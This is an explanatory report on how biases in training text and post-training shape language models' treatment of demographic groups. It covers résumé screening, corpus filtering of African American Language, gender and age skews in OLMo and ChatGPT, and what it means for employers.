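# Training-data bias in large language models and its effects on automated business decisions

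## What training-data bias is and how language models enter business decisions

Training-data bias in a large language model is a systematic difference, learned from the model's training text, in how it describes or treats groups of people. This matters to businesses because some now use such models to help make decisions about people. An employer's recruitment software, for instance, can send a model a job posting and a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant. The model returns "yes" or "no", and the software moves the application forward or sets it aside. A biased model might tend to return "yes" for one applicant and "no" for another with the same qualifications because of their names.

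In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) simulated this arrangement with 210 résumés, 14 job descriptions and four language models. They asked the models for judgments in six formats, including a yes or no, a numerical score and a choice between two applicants. Scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than yes-or-no answers did. When a model had to choose between two résumés, their order significantly affected its choice. The researchers also changed the names on the résumés to suggest different races, ethnicities and Indian castes, and found little or no bias in any of the four models. A language model can therefore be an unreliable screener without favouring any group, so employers need to test for unreliability and bias separately.

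### How a language model learns

A language model predicts text by computing a probability for each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In the interview case, the outcome depends on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after the posting and the résumé, although many recent models write out some reasoning first. A detail with no bearing on the job can shift those probabilities. A small shift can change the answer for a borderline applicant, but not for a very strong or very weak one.

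The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers so that it predicts the next word better. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not dependably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on example answers, on judgments about which of two answers is better, and on rewards for good results. "Training data" covers the text of both stages.

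Bias can enter during pretraining or post-training. If most web pages about engineers describe men, the model learns that association in pretraining along with grammar and geography, because all of these help it predict the next word. Post-training adds the preferences of whoever writes and rates the examples. Raters who like a polished style of English will teach the model to favour it, and applicants who write differently may later be at a disadvantage. Post-training can also weaken or even reverse an association learned in pretraining.

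### Four things people call bias

People use the word "bias" for a statistical skew in text, a stereotype in a model's output, different decisions about equally qualified candidates, and unlawful discrimination. Each of these can occur without the one after it.

Suppose that in a model's training text, the word "nurse" appears with "she" far more often than with "he". This is a skew, though it may be accurate, since most nurses are women. The model may not reproduce it: after post-training, the nurses in its stories may be men as often as women. If nearly all of them are women, the output contains a stereotype. A hospital that uses this model to screen job applicants may still get the same answer for Emily and Michael when their résumés are otherwise identical, because their qualifications determine the answer. If the model returns "yes" for Emily more often than for Michael, by more than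 chance would explain, there is a difference in decisions. If the hospital finds this difference in a trial with invented résumés and abandons the model, no applicant has lost anything and nobody has broken the law. If it screens real applicants this way, Michael may have a legal claim.

Discrimination can also start with the instructions given to the model. A manager who tells it to prefer women discriminates regardless of the model's training data.

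Researchers also distinguish representational harm, which comes from how people are portrayed, from allocational harm, which comes from what people are given or refused. A model that describes older workers as slow does representational harm to anyone who reads the description. A model that turns down older applicants does allocational harm, and may do so without producing an insulting word. Roy and colleagues observe that audits often report which groups a model links to which occupations without establishing whether those links affect decisions. Evidence of a stereotype is a reason to test a model's decisions, not a substitute for testing them.

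### Protected attributes, proxies and the two legal forms of discrimination

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, that the law restricts as a basis for decisions. A proxy is a detail, such as a name, postcode or dialect, from which a person or program can infer a protected attribute. Deleting the "sex" field from an application form achieves less than it seems to, because a résumé that doesn't state the applicant's sex may still list a season with a women's football team.

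*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the two forms of discrimination that American courts generally recognise. Disparate treatment means treating a person less favourably than others in a similar position because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying a rule that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group, without sufficient justification. A hospital that rejects a job applicant because he is a man commits disparate treatment. If it rejects everybody with a gap in employment, it may exclude more women than men, because more women leave work to raise children. Bias is harder to classify when a language model rates applicants differently because of their names, since nobody at the hospital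 chose to take sex into account.

Not every disparity is unlawful. Investigators commonly start with each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who succeed. They compare this with the rate of the most successful group to get the impact ratio. But Schwartz and colleagues found that regulators and courts had no uniform way to measure unlawful bias. For example, federal appeals courts disagreed on whether a claimant must show that a disparity is large enough to matter in practice as well as statistically significant.

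Disability fits this scheme poorly. Claims under the Americans with Disabilities Act often concern "screen out", in which a disability lowers a person's score on an assessment and they lose a job opportunity. An applicant who spent two years in medical treatment may lose an interview because the model marks down employment gaps. That can happen even if disabled applicants as a group succeed as often as everyone else, because disabilities differ so much. Schwartz and colleagues warn that an employer can remove every difference between group averages and still screen out people with disabilities.

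### NIST's three kinds of bias

Schwartz and colleagues also sort AI bias by its origin:

- Systemic bias comes from the procedures and practices of institutions that advantage some groups and disadvantage others. It requires no conscious prejudice, only that most people follow the existing rules.
- Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts that people use to reach a judgment or to fill in what they do not know. NIST, in a plain-language summary of the publication, gives the example of authorities who let a person's neighbourhood influence whether they consider that person a suspect.
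- Statistical or computational bias arises when the data do not represent the population, or when the method of processing them distorts the result. The error runs consistently in one direction, whereas random errors tend to cancel out.

Systemic, human and statistical bias can all reach a model that screens résumés. Systemic bias enters through the written record of an industry that hired few women for decades, because few women hold senior posts in that record. Raters add human bias in post-training when they prefer answers that sound like a colleague's. Statistical bias arises when developers collect little writing by older or disabled people, which gives the model only a small sample to learn from. Human bias can also enter after training, when a recruiter accepts the model's answer without checking it, and no change to the training data would prevent that.

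The division shows why better sampling solves only part of the problem. If a collection of text represented an industry's workforce perfectly, a statistician would call it unbiased, but a model trained on it would still absorb the industry's history of hiring few women. Schwartz and colleagues say that organisations often rely on overly technical solutions, and that no one can eliminate the risk of bias in an AI system.

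### Language models and older scoring software

Businesses were automating decisions long before language models existed, and reports on "AI bias" often mix the older systems with language models. A conventional credit-scoring model turns a fixed list of fields, such as income, debts and missed payments, into a single number. Its developers fit it to records of past loans, so its biases come mainly from those records and from the choice of fields. Some recruitment software is even simpler and searches résumés for keywords the employer has chosen.

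A business that uses a language model usually buys access to one that another company trained on general text, which the business did not select and mostly cannot inspect. The model also processes whole documents, so an applicant's name, hobbies and phrasing reach it unless someone removes them first. Because one model can process résumés for one customer and insurance claims for another, the same bias can appear in otherwise unrelated decisions.

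Older software is not necessarily fairer than language models. A scoring model fitted to decades of a bank's discriminatory lending will repeat that discrimination. The bank can remove a suspect field from a scorecard, but it cannot do the same with an association that a language model has absorbed from millions of pages. Evidence about one kind of software also does not easily apply to the other. Whether the lawsuit against Workday, a maker of recruitment software, is evidence about language models depends on which kind of software screened the applicants.

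Statistics on AI use also need careful reading, because they can include much more than language models. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75% of the financial firms surveyed used AI, but that foundation models, the family of large general-purpose models that includes language models, accounted for only 17% of the uses. That share has probably risen since.

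### How widely businesses use them

British official figures distinguish most clearly between the technologies. In June 2026, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI, up from about 12% in late 2023. Businesses could report several types. Language models were the most common, used by 18% of businesses, while 16% used AI to create visual content and 12% used machine learning to process data, the category closest to older scoring software. Only 10% of the businesses that used AI said they used it extensively.

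American estimates vary more. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) estimated that 19.8% of businesses used AI of any kind in early May 2026. The rate was 33.9% in finance and insurance, around 14% in retail, and 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compared the bureau's figures for late 2025 with much higher ones from a survey of senior executives, which put 78% of the labour force at firms that used AI and 54% at firms that used language models.

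Allen attributes much of the gap to the difference between counting firms and counting workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56.2% of the workforce, and they adopt AI most. Later Census figures suggest that this difference explains only part of the gap. When Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighted the bureau's survey by employment, the share using AI rose from 18% to 32%, about a quarter of the way to 78%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from other differences Allen mentions, such as question wording, how much respondents know, and the pressure on executives to report that they use AI. Allen regards the executives' survey as an upper bound on workers' access to AI tools, and its 54% figure for language models should be treated the same way.

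SHRM, an American association of human-resources professionals, reported in *The State of AI in HR 2026* that 39% of its respondents' organisations used AI in human resources in December 2025 and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it in human resources. SHRM has also said that seven of the ten most common uses are in recruiting, including résumé screening and candidate matching. These figures cover all AI, including software that only parses résumés or schedules interviews. SHRM also drew them from its own research panel and did not weight them to match employers in general, so they are less reliable than the official surveys.

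The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found AI at the pilot stage or beyond in customer support (74%), fraud detection (58%) and credit risk modelling (54%). These figures cover every kind of AI, and scoring software has traditionally handled credit risk and fraud, so they don't show how many lenders use a language model to assess borrowers. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the 628 organisations surveyed included AI vendors and regulators as well as financial firms.

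It is harder to establish how much these systems decide than how many businesses use them. Bonney and colleagues found that the most common use of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) in workers' tasks was writing or editing, at 85%, while document analysis, the task nearest to reading résumés or loan files, was at 47%. Two thirds of the firms that used AI said it only assisted with tasks and replaced none. Roughly one business in ten answered the survey, but that still gave about 117,000 responses.

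A firm can truthfully report that AI only assists its staff even if a language model has already determined which applications a recruiter will open. Roy and colleagues similarly point out that when recruiters keep formal authority over hiring, the screening system can still influence which applications get their attention and how candidates are characterised before they look.

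## How bias in the training text becomes bias in the model

People write text, crawlers copy some of it, developers filter the copies, and pretraining adjusts the language model to predict what remains. Bias can enter, grow or shrink at any of these four steps. Researchers can trace it through all four only when a developer publishes its training text. The makers of the leading commercial models do not, so most of the evidence comes from smaller, open models.

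### Who writes the web

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 open corpora (collections of training text) and found that ten took at least 78% of their documents from Common Crawl.

People who publish websites are not representative of the population. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers 10.3 million English-language websites that included a page describing their creator. About three quarters belonged to organisations. Among the individuals, the most common field was arts, design, entertainment, sport and media. Most of the sites that named a location were American or British. The researchers did not record race or gender because few of these pages state them.

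Edited sources have gaps too. Fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, according to research cited in *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024). Wikipedia influences models more than its size suggests, because developers often use it as the standard of good writing when they filter the rest of the web.

### What developers filter out

A raw crawl contains spam, menus, error messages and pages in many languages, so developers discard much of it. Language filters estimate whether a page is in English. Toxicity filters look for abusive or sexual content, using either a list of banned words or a classifier, a small program trained to sort text into categories. Some quality filters apply rules about length, repetition and symbols, while others compare each page with a reference collection such as Wikipedia. To make this comparison, developers may train a small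 language model on the reference text and drop the pages it predicts badly, or train a classifier to tell the reference text from ordinary web pages. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer method, in which developers use an existing language model to rate each page.

A filter built on a reference collection scores pages by how closely they resemble that collection, and some people's writing resembles Wikipedia more than others' does. Lucy and colleagues tested ten language and quality filters that developers had used for models such as GPT-3 and LLaMA. For most of them, they simulated a strict version that kept only the highest-scoring tenth of pages and a lenient version that removed only the lowest-scoring tenth. One filter copied GPT-3's, which used Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as its reference text. Its strict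 version kept 38% of the pages from news correspondents' websites. Its lenient version removed 33% of the pages from home inspectors' websites and 23% of those from estate agents'. If occupation had made no difference, each figure would have been about 10%.

Across the quality filters that scored pages, people in less prestigious occupations lost slightly more of their pages. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language. The filter misclassified the English on others as another language because the text contained names of local people, products and places.

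Some of the results were unexpected. The researchers had expected filters to favour the polished prose of organisations, but the filters generally kept more pages by individuals. They also found no significant relationship between a country's wealth and its scores. In an earlier experiment that Lucy and colleagues describe, however, a GPT-3-style filter gave higher scores to high-school newspapers from richer, more educated and more urban areas. All these filters are several years old. Lucy and colleagues also tested each one separately, whereas developers apply several in sequence, so the combined effect could be larger or smaller.

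Toxicity filters based on word lists cannot distinguish an insult from a discussion of the people insulted. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four toxicity filters on sentences from Common Crawl. One was a list of sexual vocabulary that developers used to build C4, a widely used corpus. Of the sentences that at least one filter flagged, this list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender). A list of racist and misogynist slurs showed a small difference in the other direction because it contains no vocabulary specific to transgender people.

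Two annotators then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters had flagged. The filters' overall error rate may differ from this figure, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and both annotators were linguistics students working with the research team. Still, the result suggests that word lists discard a good deal of harmless text about the groups they are partly meant to protect.

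### African American Language in 12 corpora

Deas and colleagues give the most detailed account of what happens to one group's language. They studied African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English used by many Black Americans, in which, for example, "he be driving" means that he drives habitually. They ran a classifier over the 12 corpora and counted the documents for which African American Language was the most likely label. The table gives their results for eight of the corpora.

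| Corpus | Documents in the corpus | Share classified as African American Language |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 20.8 billion (sampled) | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 48.6 billion (sampled) | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.2 billion (sampled) | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |

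Deas and colleagues cite RedPajama's 0.007%, or about one document in 15,000, in their abstract. FineWeb-Edu's share was even lower, but they treated it as a baseline because its developers kept only highly educational text. RedPajama-v2, which was filtered relatively little, had the highest share.

Comparing C4 with a version made without the word list shows the effect of that single filter. The list reduces the whole corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%, and the documents classified as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%.

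These counts are rough. Three native speakers of African American Language read a sample of the flagged C4 texts and found features of it in only 23.0% to 44.7% of them, depending on the classifier's confidence. Oddly, the rate was lowest where the classifier was most confident. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The classifier must also have missed some examples, such as dialogue inside a long document in mainstream English. The counts are good evidence that African American Language is rare in training text, but weaker evidence of how rare it is.

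Much of what does get through is a poor sample of how people speak. The annotators judged that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found features of African American Language were unlikely to be written by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a person, and others came from companies imitating the style on social media. About 12% of the flagged C4 documents overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. The annotators also rated 28.9% of the texts as inappropriate for a language model to generate and 24.5% as reinforcing stereotypes. They agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict on the first question and not at all on the second, so these two percentages reflect individual opinion.

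Deas and colleagues compared how 16 automated filters scored African American Language and mainstream English from the same pool of web pages. Thirteen gave African American Language lower scores, which makes its removal more likely. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference text, so filters based on formal writing do not always score the dialect lower. In a second test, most filters gave higher scores to transcripts of real conversation than to lyrics or tweets. These transcripts are scarce online, and the researchers suspect the choice of sources matters more than the choice of filter.

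Developers have little incentive to correct this. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that the makers of DCLM-Baseline chose their quality filter because it produced models that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks draw on material such as academic exams, which contain hardly any African American Language, so a model can get worse at the dialect without its scores falling. Deas and colleagues did not test any models, but they warn that poor representation of the dialect may reinforce the discrimination against its speakers that other researchers have found.

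### How prediction reproduces a skew

Suppose that after the words "The engineer said that", 80% of the sentences in a model's training text continue with "he" and 20% with "she". Pretraining penalises the model according to the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is small for a word the model considered likely and large for one it considered unlikely. If the model gives "he" a probability of *q* and "she" the remaining 1 − *q*, its average penalty is

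−0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*).

The average penalty is lowest when 0.8/*q* = 0.2/(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability the model gives the more common word. This gives *q* = 0.8. A model that treats the two words as equally likely has an average penalty of 0.69. At *q* = 0.8 the penalty falls to 0.50, and at 0.99 it rises to 0.93 because each "she" now carries a large penalty. Training of this kind therefore pushes the model to match the proportion in the text, since evening it out or exaggerating it would make the model's predictions of the text worse.

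Software can exaggerate a model's bias when it turns the model's probabilities into words. If the model gives an 80% probability that an engineer is a man, and the software draws words at random according to their probabilities, about 80% of the engineers will be men. If the software always takes the most likely word, all of them will be. Settings in between include temperature, which makes likely words more likely when it is below 1. A temperature of 0.7 would turn 80% into about 88%.

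Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.52 for one applicant and 0.48 for another whose résumé differs only in the name. Software that always takes the more likely answer will accept the first applicant and reject the second every time.

A real model estimates probabilities for sentences it has never seen from what it has learned about similar ones, rather than storing a table of sentences and percentages. Whether its output matches the proportions in its training text therefore has to be measured.

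### From the Dolma corpus to OLMo

Thaler and colleagues made that measurement with OLMo 7B, whose developers published both the model and Dolma, its pretraining corpus. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved a sample of 100,000 documents and counted how often words such as "she" and "him" appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest share of female words, at 84.8%. For most occupations, women's share in Dolma was also lower than their share of the American workforce, so the makeup of the workforce doesn't fully explain the imbalance.

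The researchers next had the model write about each occupation, using 23 prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]" and four settings for choosing words. They did the same with two later versions of the model. Its developers had trained one version on example answers, a step called instruction tuning, and the other on both example answers and preference data, which pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one. The three versions produced more than three million responses. The researchers counted a response as female if all its gendered words were female and as male if all were male, and they discarded the rest.

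Occupations that appeared with more female words in Dolma also got more female responses from the base model, and the correlation was strong. Prompts and settings together explained less than 3% of the variation. All four settings involved some random choice, so the researchers did not test software that always picks the most likely word, which should exaggerate the data's bias most according to the worked example.

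To measure amplification, Thaler and colleagues subtracted the percentage of women in the data from the percentage in the output and averaged the result over all occupations. A negative number means that, on average, women made up a smaller share of the output than of the data, so if men dominated the data, the output was even more unequal. A separate measure gives the average distance from an even split, in either direction.

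| | Women's share compared with Dolma | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma corpus | n/a | 25 points |
| OLMo 7B base model | −8.5 points | 35 points |
| After example answers | +10.5 points | 21 points |
| After example answers and preferences | +27.1 points | 25 points |

The base model was therefore more skewed than its training data. The first round of later training brought the output closer to an even split between men and women. By the end of the second round, the average distance from an even split was as large as in Dolma, but women were now over-represented in most occupations. Women's share rose by 46.6 points in computing and mathematics but by 10.0 points in construction, so the jobs most associated with men kept part of that association.

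Copying cannot fully explain the reversal, because the text used for later training also mentioned men more often than women. In the example answers, 61% of the gendered associations were male. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the preference data pushed the model away from stereotypes, because the rejected answers were more unbalanced than the accepted ones.

The exact sizes of these changes are less reliable than their direction. The researchers counted words within sentences in the corpus but classified whole responses in the output, so part of the base model's 8.5-point shift may come from the difference in method. They also gave the base model unfinished sentences and the later versions full requests, such as one to describe a suitable candidate. Some of the apparent effect of later training may come from that change in prompts.

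### What the model learns about names

Résumés rarely contain "he" or "she", but they include the applicant's name. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) examines how four open models represent 470 first names. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the lists for pairs such as "she" and "he" and calculated the main direction in which they differed. They then measured how far each name lay along that direction. In all four models, a name's position correlated with the proportion of Americans with that name who are female.

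A name's position also depended on context. Mentioning nursing moved names towards the female end, and mentioning comedy moved them towards the male end. Names common among both women and men moved the most.

An and colleagues tested whether this affected a task by taking biographies with the names and pronouns removed, inserting each of the 470 names in turn, and asking the four models for the person's occupation. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, recognised pastors more often when they had masculine names and dietitians more often when they had feminine ones. Only the names had changed, so they caused the difference.

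The role of the internal representation is less certain. In two models with reported figures, the measure based on it correlated with the bias in the answers at 0.61 and 0.76 across 28 occupations. But it missed bias for some occupations, such as nurses and journalists, and falsely indicated bias for others, including physicians and accountants. An employer could not rely on such a measure to decide whether a model is safe to use.

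Models acquire associations of this kind early. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested saved copies of models from successive points in training. They gave each copy pairs of sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent, and recorded how often it assigned the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. In the smallest OLMo 2 model they tested, this preference rose fastest in the first 7% of pretraining, at about the time the model was acquiring basic language ability.

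Yahia and colleagues also checked the pairs against samples of the models' training text. Consistent with the worked example, the more strongly the text linked a group with the stereotyped word rather than the alternative, the more the model tended to prefer the stereotype. This correlation was absent before training and consistently significant from the 2,000th training step.

### Women's ages online and in ChatGPT's résumés

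The pronouns in Dolma at least partly follow real differences in who does which job, but an association between women and youth has less basis in fact. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025, *Nature*) reports that census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the American workforce, yet women appeared younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. The census does not publish ages by both gender and occupation, so the researchers could compare the images with it only across broad industries. In production and in services, women were older than men in every census year they examined, while Google's images showed the men as older.

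To study text, the researchers analysed the representations inside language models. In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, occupations and social roles more strongly associated with men also tended to be more strongly associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 categories. Eight other models showed the same pattern. Thaler and colleagues measured text and model separately, but this part of the study used the models to measure the text, so it does not compare the two.

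In June 2024, the researchers also had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, giving it one of 16 female or 16 male names each time. On average, applicants with female names were 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience than those with male names. The female and male names were similar in popularity, ethnicity and perceived age, and the requests were otherwise the same, so the gender of the name is the likely cause of these differences.

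The researchers then had ChatGPT score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants received higher scores, and age raised men's scores slightly more than women's, by about 0.04 points per additional year, or a little over one point across 30 years. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men. ChatGPT was scoring résumés it had written, with different dates and experience, so the scores do not establish how it would treat a man and a woman with identical histories.

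Online images can also affect what people believe. Guilbeault and colleagues recruited 500 Americans, 459 of whom completed the experiment, and randomly assigned them to search Google Images either for occupations or for unrelated things such as apples. Compared with the group that searched for unrelated things, participants who chose a picture of a woman estimated the average age in that occupation to be 1.75 years lower, and those who chose a picture of a man estimated it to be 0.64 years higher. The random assignment supports the claim that searching for images changed people's estimates. The evidence that the picture's gender affected them is weaker, because participants chose the picture themselves. If people carry such beliefs into their writing, they may add to the skew in future training text, but the experiment did not measure writing.

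The claim that ChatGPT learned the age gap from web text is an inference, because OpenAI has not published the text it used, and post-training may have created or altered the gap. Guilbeault and colleagues leave the causes to future research, but mention as one possibility that Reddit users and Wikipedia editors are disproportionately male.

### Experiments that change the training text

A base model learns about people only from text, so in a broad sense its associations must come from that text, but correlations like those in OLMo cannot establish which feature of the text is responsible. Pronouns near the word "engineer" are easy to count, for example, but the counts may be a proxy for another feature, such as which engineers get whole articles written about them. To isolate a cause, researchers have to change one feature of the text and retrain the model. *Causal methods for LLM development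 and evaluation* (2026) points out that retraining a full-sized model for every candidate data mixture is often infeasible.

Small models are cheap enough to train that researchers can change the training text and measure the effect on bias. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), researchers took a small corpus and added a gender-reversed copy after every sentence containing a gendered word, which made the corpus about 59% larger and balanced it between women and men. The model's measured bias grew steadily during pretraining on the original corpus, but this growth largely stopped with the balanced one. As a control, adding the same number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences reduced bias only slightly, so the balance between genders caused most of the improvement, at least in a model of this size. *Rewriting History* (2025) proposes a more targeted version, which swaps the pronouns only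 in documents that mention particular professions.

Broader changes to the data have less predictable effects. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models trained the same way on different pretraining data. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral on two tests of stereotyping, but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the same two tests. Keeping only the tenth of documents that one quality filter ranked highest raised the stereotype score by 3.7 percentage points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

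Some of these differences may be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues also examined ten copies of a smaller model that were trained on the same data and differed only in the random numbers used. The copies' overall scores on the same test varied by 3.9 points, about as much as the largest effect of the quality filter. Their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4 points. A developer's statement that it filtered its training data therefore gives a business little basis for predicting which groups the resulting model will favour.

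## How later training changes the bias

Businesses rarely use base models. A model used to screen résumés has usually gone through post-training, which gives its developers another chance to change how it treats different groups. The results vary by group and by whether the group is named in the text or only implied.

### Where people's judgments enter

Developers commonly divide post-training into training on example answers, preference training and reinforcement learning. OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is useful for studying these stages because the institute published the training data and a copy of the model after each one.

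Training on example answers is still next-word prediction, but the text now consists of requests paired with good answers. People decide which requests to include and what makes an answer good, and they either write the answers or have another model write them.

In preference training, raters (or a model standing in for them) choose between two answers, and training makes the chosen answer more likely and the other less likely. Some developers first train a reward model to predict the raters' choices and then use it to score new answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often scored African American Language below mainstream English and were about 4% less accurate on it.

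Preference training can also turn raters' mild preference into a strong habit in the model. Suppose raters choose a polished answer over a plain one 60% of the time, odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. In the standard mathematical form of preference training, the ideal solution multiplies the model's odds of giving the polished answer by 1.5^(1/β), where β sets how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. With β = 0.1, a common choice, the multiplier is 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that previously gave the two answers equally often would then give the polished one 98% of the time. Real training only approximates this solution, but the contrast with pretraining is large, because pretraining pushes a model to match the proportions in its text.

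In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OLMo 3's tasks have answers that a program can check. People still choose the tasks and write the scoring rules, but a rule that checks a calculation does not directly affect how the model treats job applicants.

### Hiring decisions by 29 models

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 20 post-trained models and nine base models on 177 American occupations. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates from public labour-market data. They made eight versions of each résumé, one for every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not disabled, and each version stated all three attributes outright. Each model made 70,800 choices, each between two candidates with different qualifications.

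After accounting for qualifications, the post-trained models on average selected women 13% more often than men, Black candidates 8% more often than white candidates, and disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability. A 13% advantage means that a model choosing between a man and a woman who are otherwise identical picks the woman about 53 times in 100. Every post-trained model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. Some models favoured disabled candidates, so the 6% average is a poor guide to any particular model.

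Human employers show a different pattern. Wang and colleagues compared the models with a meta-analysis of 169 experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to employers. Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than white applicants, disabled applicants received 41% fewer than non-disabled applicants, and women received 4% more than men. The comparison is evidence that racial bias in the models differs in direction from racial bias among employers. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effects, because an employer can reject every applicant, whereas the models had to choose one of two candidates.

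Wang and colleagues compared ten post-trained models with their base versions to isolate the effect of post-training. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

### Greater bias or greater responsiveness

These percentages sound dramatic partly because the base models hardly responded to anything on the résumé. Wang and colleagues estimated how much each detail counted with the equation

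ln(chance of selecting candidate A ÷ chance of selecting candidate B) = sum of (weight × difference between A and B).

A weight of zero means the detail makes no difference. The table gives the weights for the ten pairs of models, with the estimated change added to the base figure.

| Detail | Base models | After post-training | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.026 | +0.126 | 396% |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | 413% |
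| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 152% |
| One more year of education | +0.021 | +0.097 | 352% |
| One more year of work experience | +0.094 | +0.399 | 326% |
| Higher general skills (one standard deviation) | +0.074 | +0.304 | 310% |
| Higher grades (one standard deviation) | +0.142 | +0.496 | 249% |
| Technology skills | +0.088 | +0.295 | 235% |

Post-training increased the weights for qualifications to between 3.4 and 4.5 times their original size. The weights for women and Black candidates grew only a little more, to about five times. The disability penalty grew to 2.5 times, a smaller increase than for any of the qualifications. If post-training had only made the models respond more strongly to résumés, all the weights would have grown by a similar factor.

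Dividing each demographic weight by the weight for education converts it into years of education. Being female helped a candidate as much as about 1.2 years of education in the base models and 1.3 years after post-training. For being Black, the figure rose from 0.9 years to 1.0. Being disabled hurt a candidate as much as losing 1.6 years of education before post-training and 0.9 years after. These conversions are rough because the base models' weights are so small, but they suggest that most of the growth came from the models responding more strongly in general. Relative to education, post-training reduced the disability penalty.

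For an applicant, however, the absolute size of the penalty matters more than its size relative to a year of education. A base model chooses almost at random, so it consistently penalises hardly anyone, but a post-trained model's small preferences can decide close cases.

The results behind this average also varied by résumé and by job. When a résumé listed no work experience, post-training added a further penalty for women, Black candidates and disabled candidates, which was largest for disabled candidates. People who have been out of work because of illness are especially likely to submit such a résumé. The disability penalty was also larger in occupations that employ more disabled people, and the advantage for women increased with the occupation's wage.

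### What OLMo 3's training examples contain

Wang and colleagues searched OLMo 3's example answers for the source of the difference between groups. They used a language model to classify the 110,295 examples about safety, out of about 2.15 million. Human annotators agreed with at least 98% of the labels they checked. Disability came up in 4.6% of the safety examples, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap was wider for content that supported a group's equality, which was 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race.

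This could explain why post-training did not give disabled candidates the advantage it gave women and Black candidates. But a comparison of three groups in one model's data cannot establish the cause, and the base models had penalised disabled candidates before any of this training. Wang and colleagues also found that after post-training, in the final layer of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the labels for women and Black candidates moved the model further towards selecting the candidate, while the label for disabled candidates moved it slightly away. This shows the asymmetry in the model's internal calculations but not which training examples produced it. To find out, researchers would have to add examples about disability and retrain the model.

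Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed a smaller OLMo 3 model through every stage of training. They asked it for short stories about people in 15 occupations without specifying gender, and a second model classified the main character's gender. The table gives the odds of a female character compared with the base model. The last column converts those odds into a share of female characters, assuming that exactly half of the base model's characters were female.

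| Stage completed | Odds compared with the base model | 95% confidence interval | Share of women, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 2.31 times | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| Preference training | 2.77 times | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 times | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

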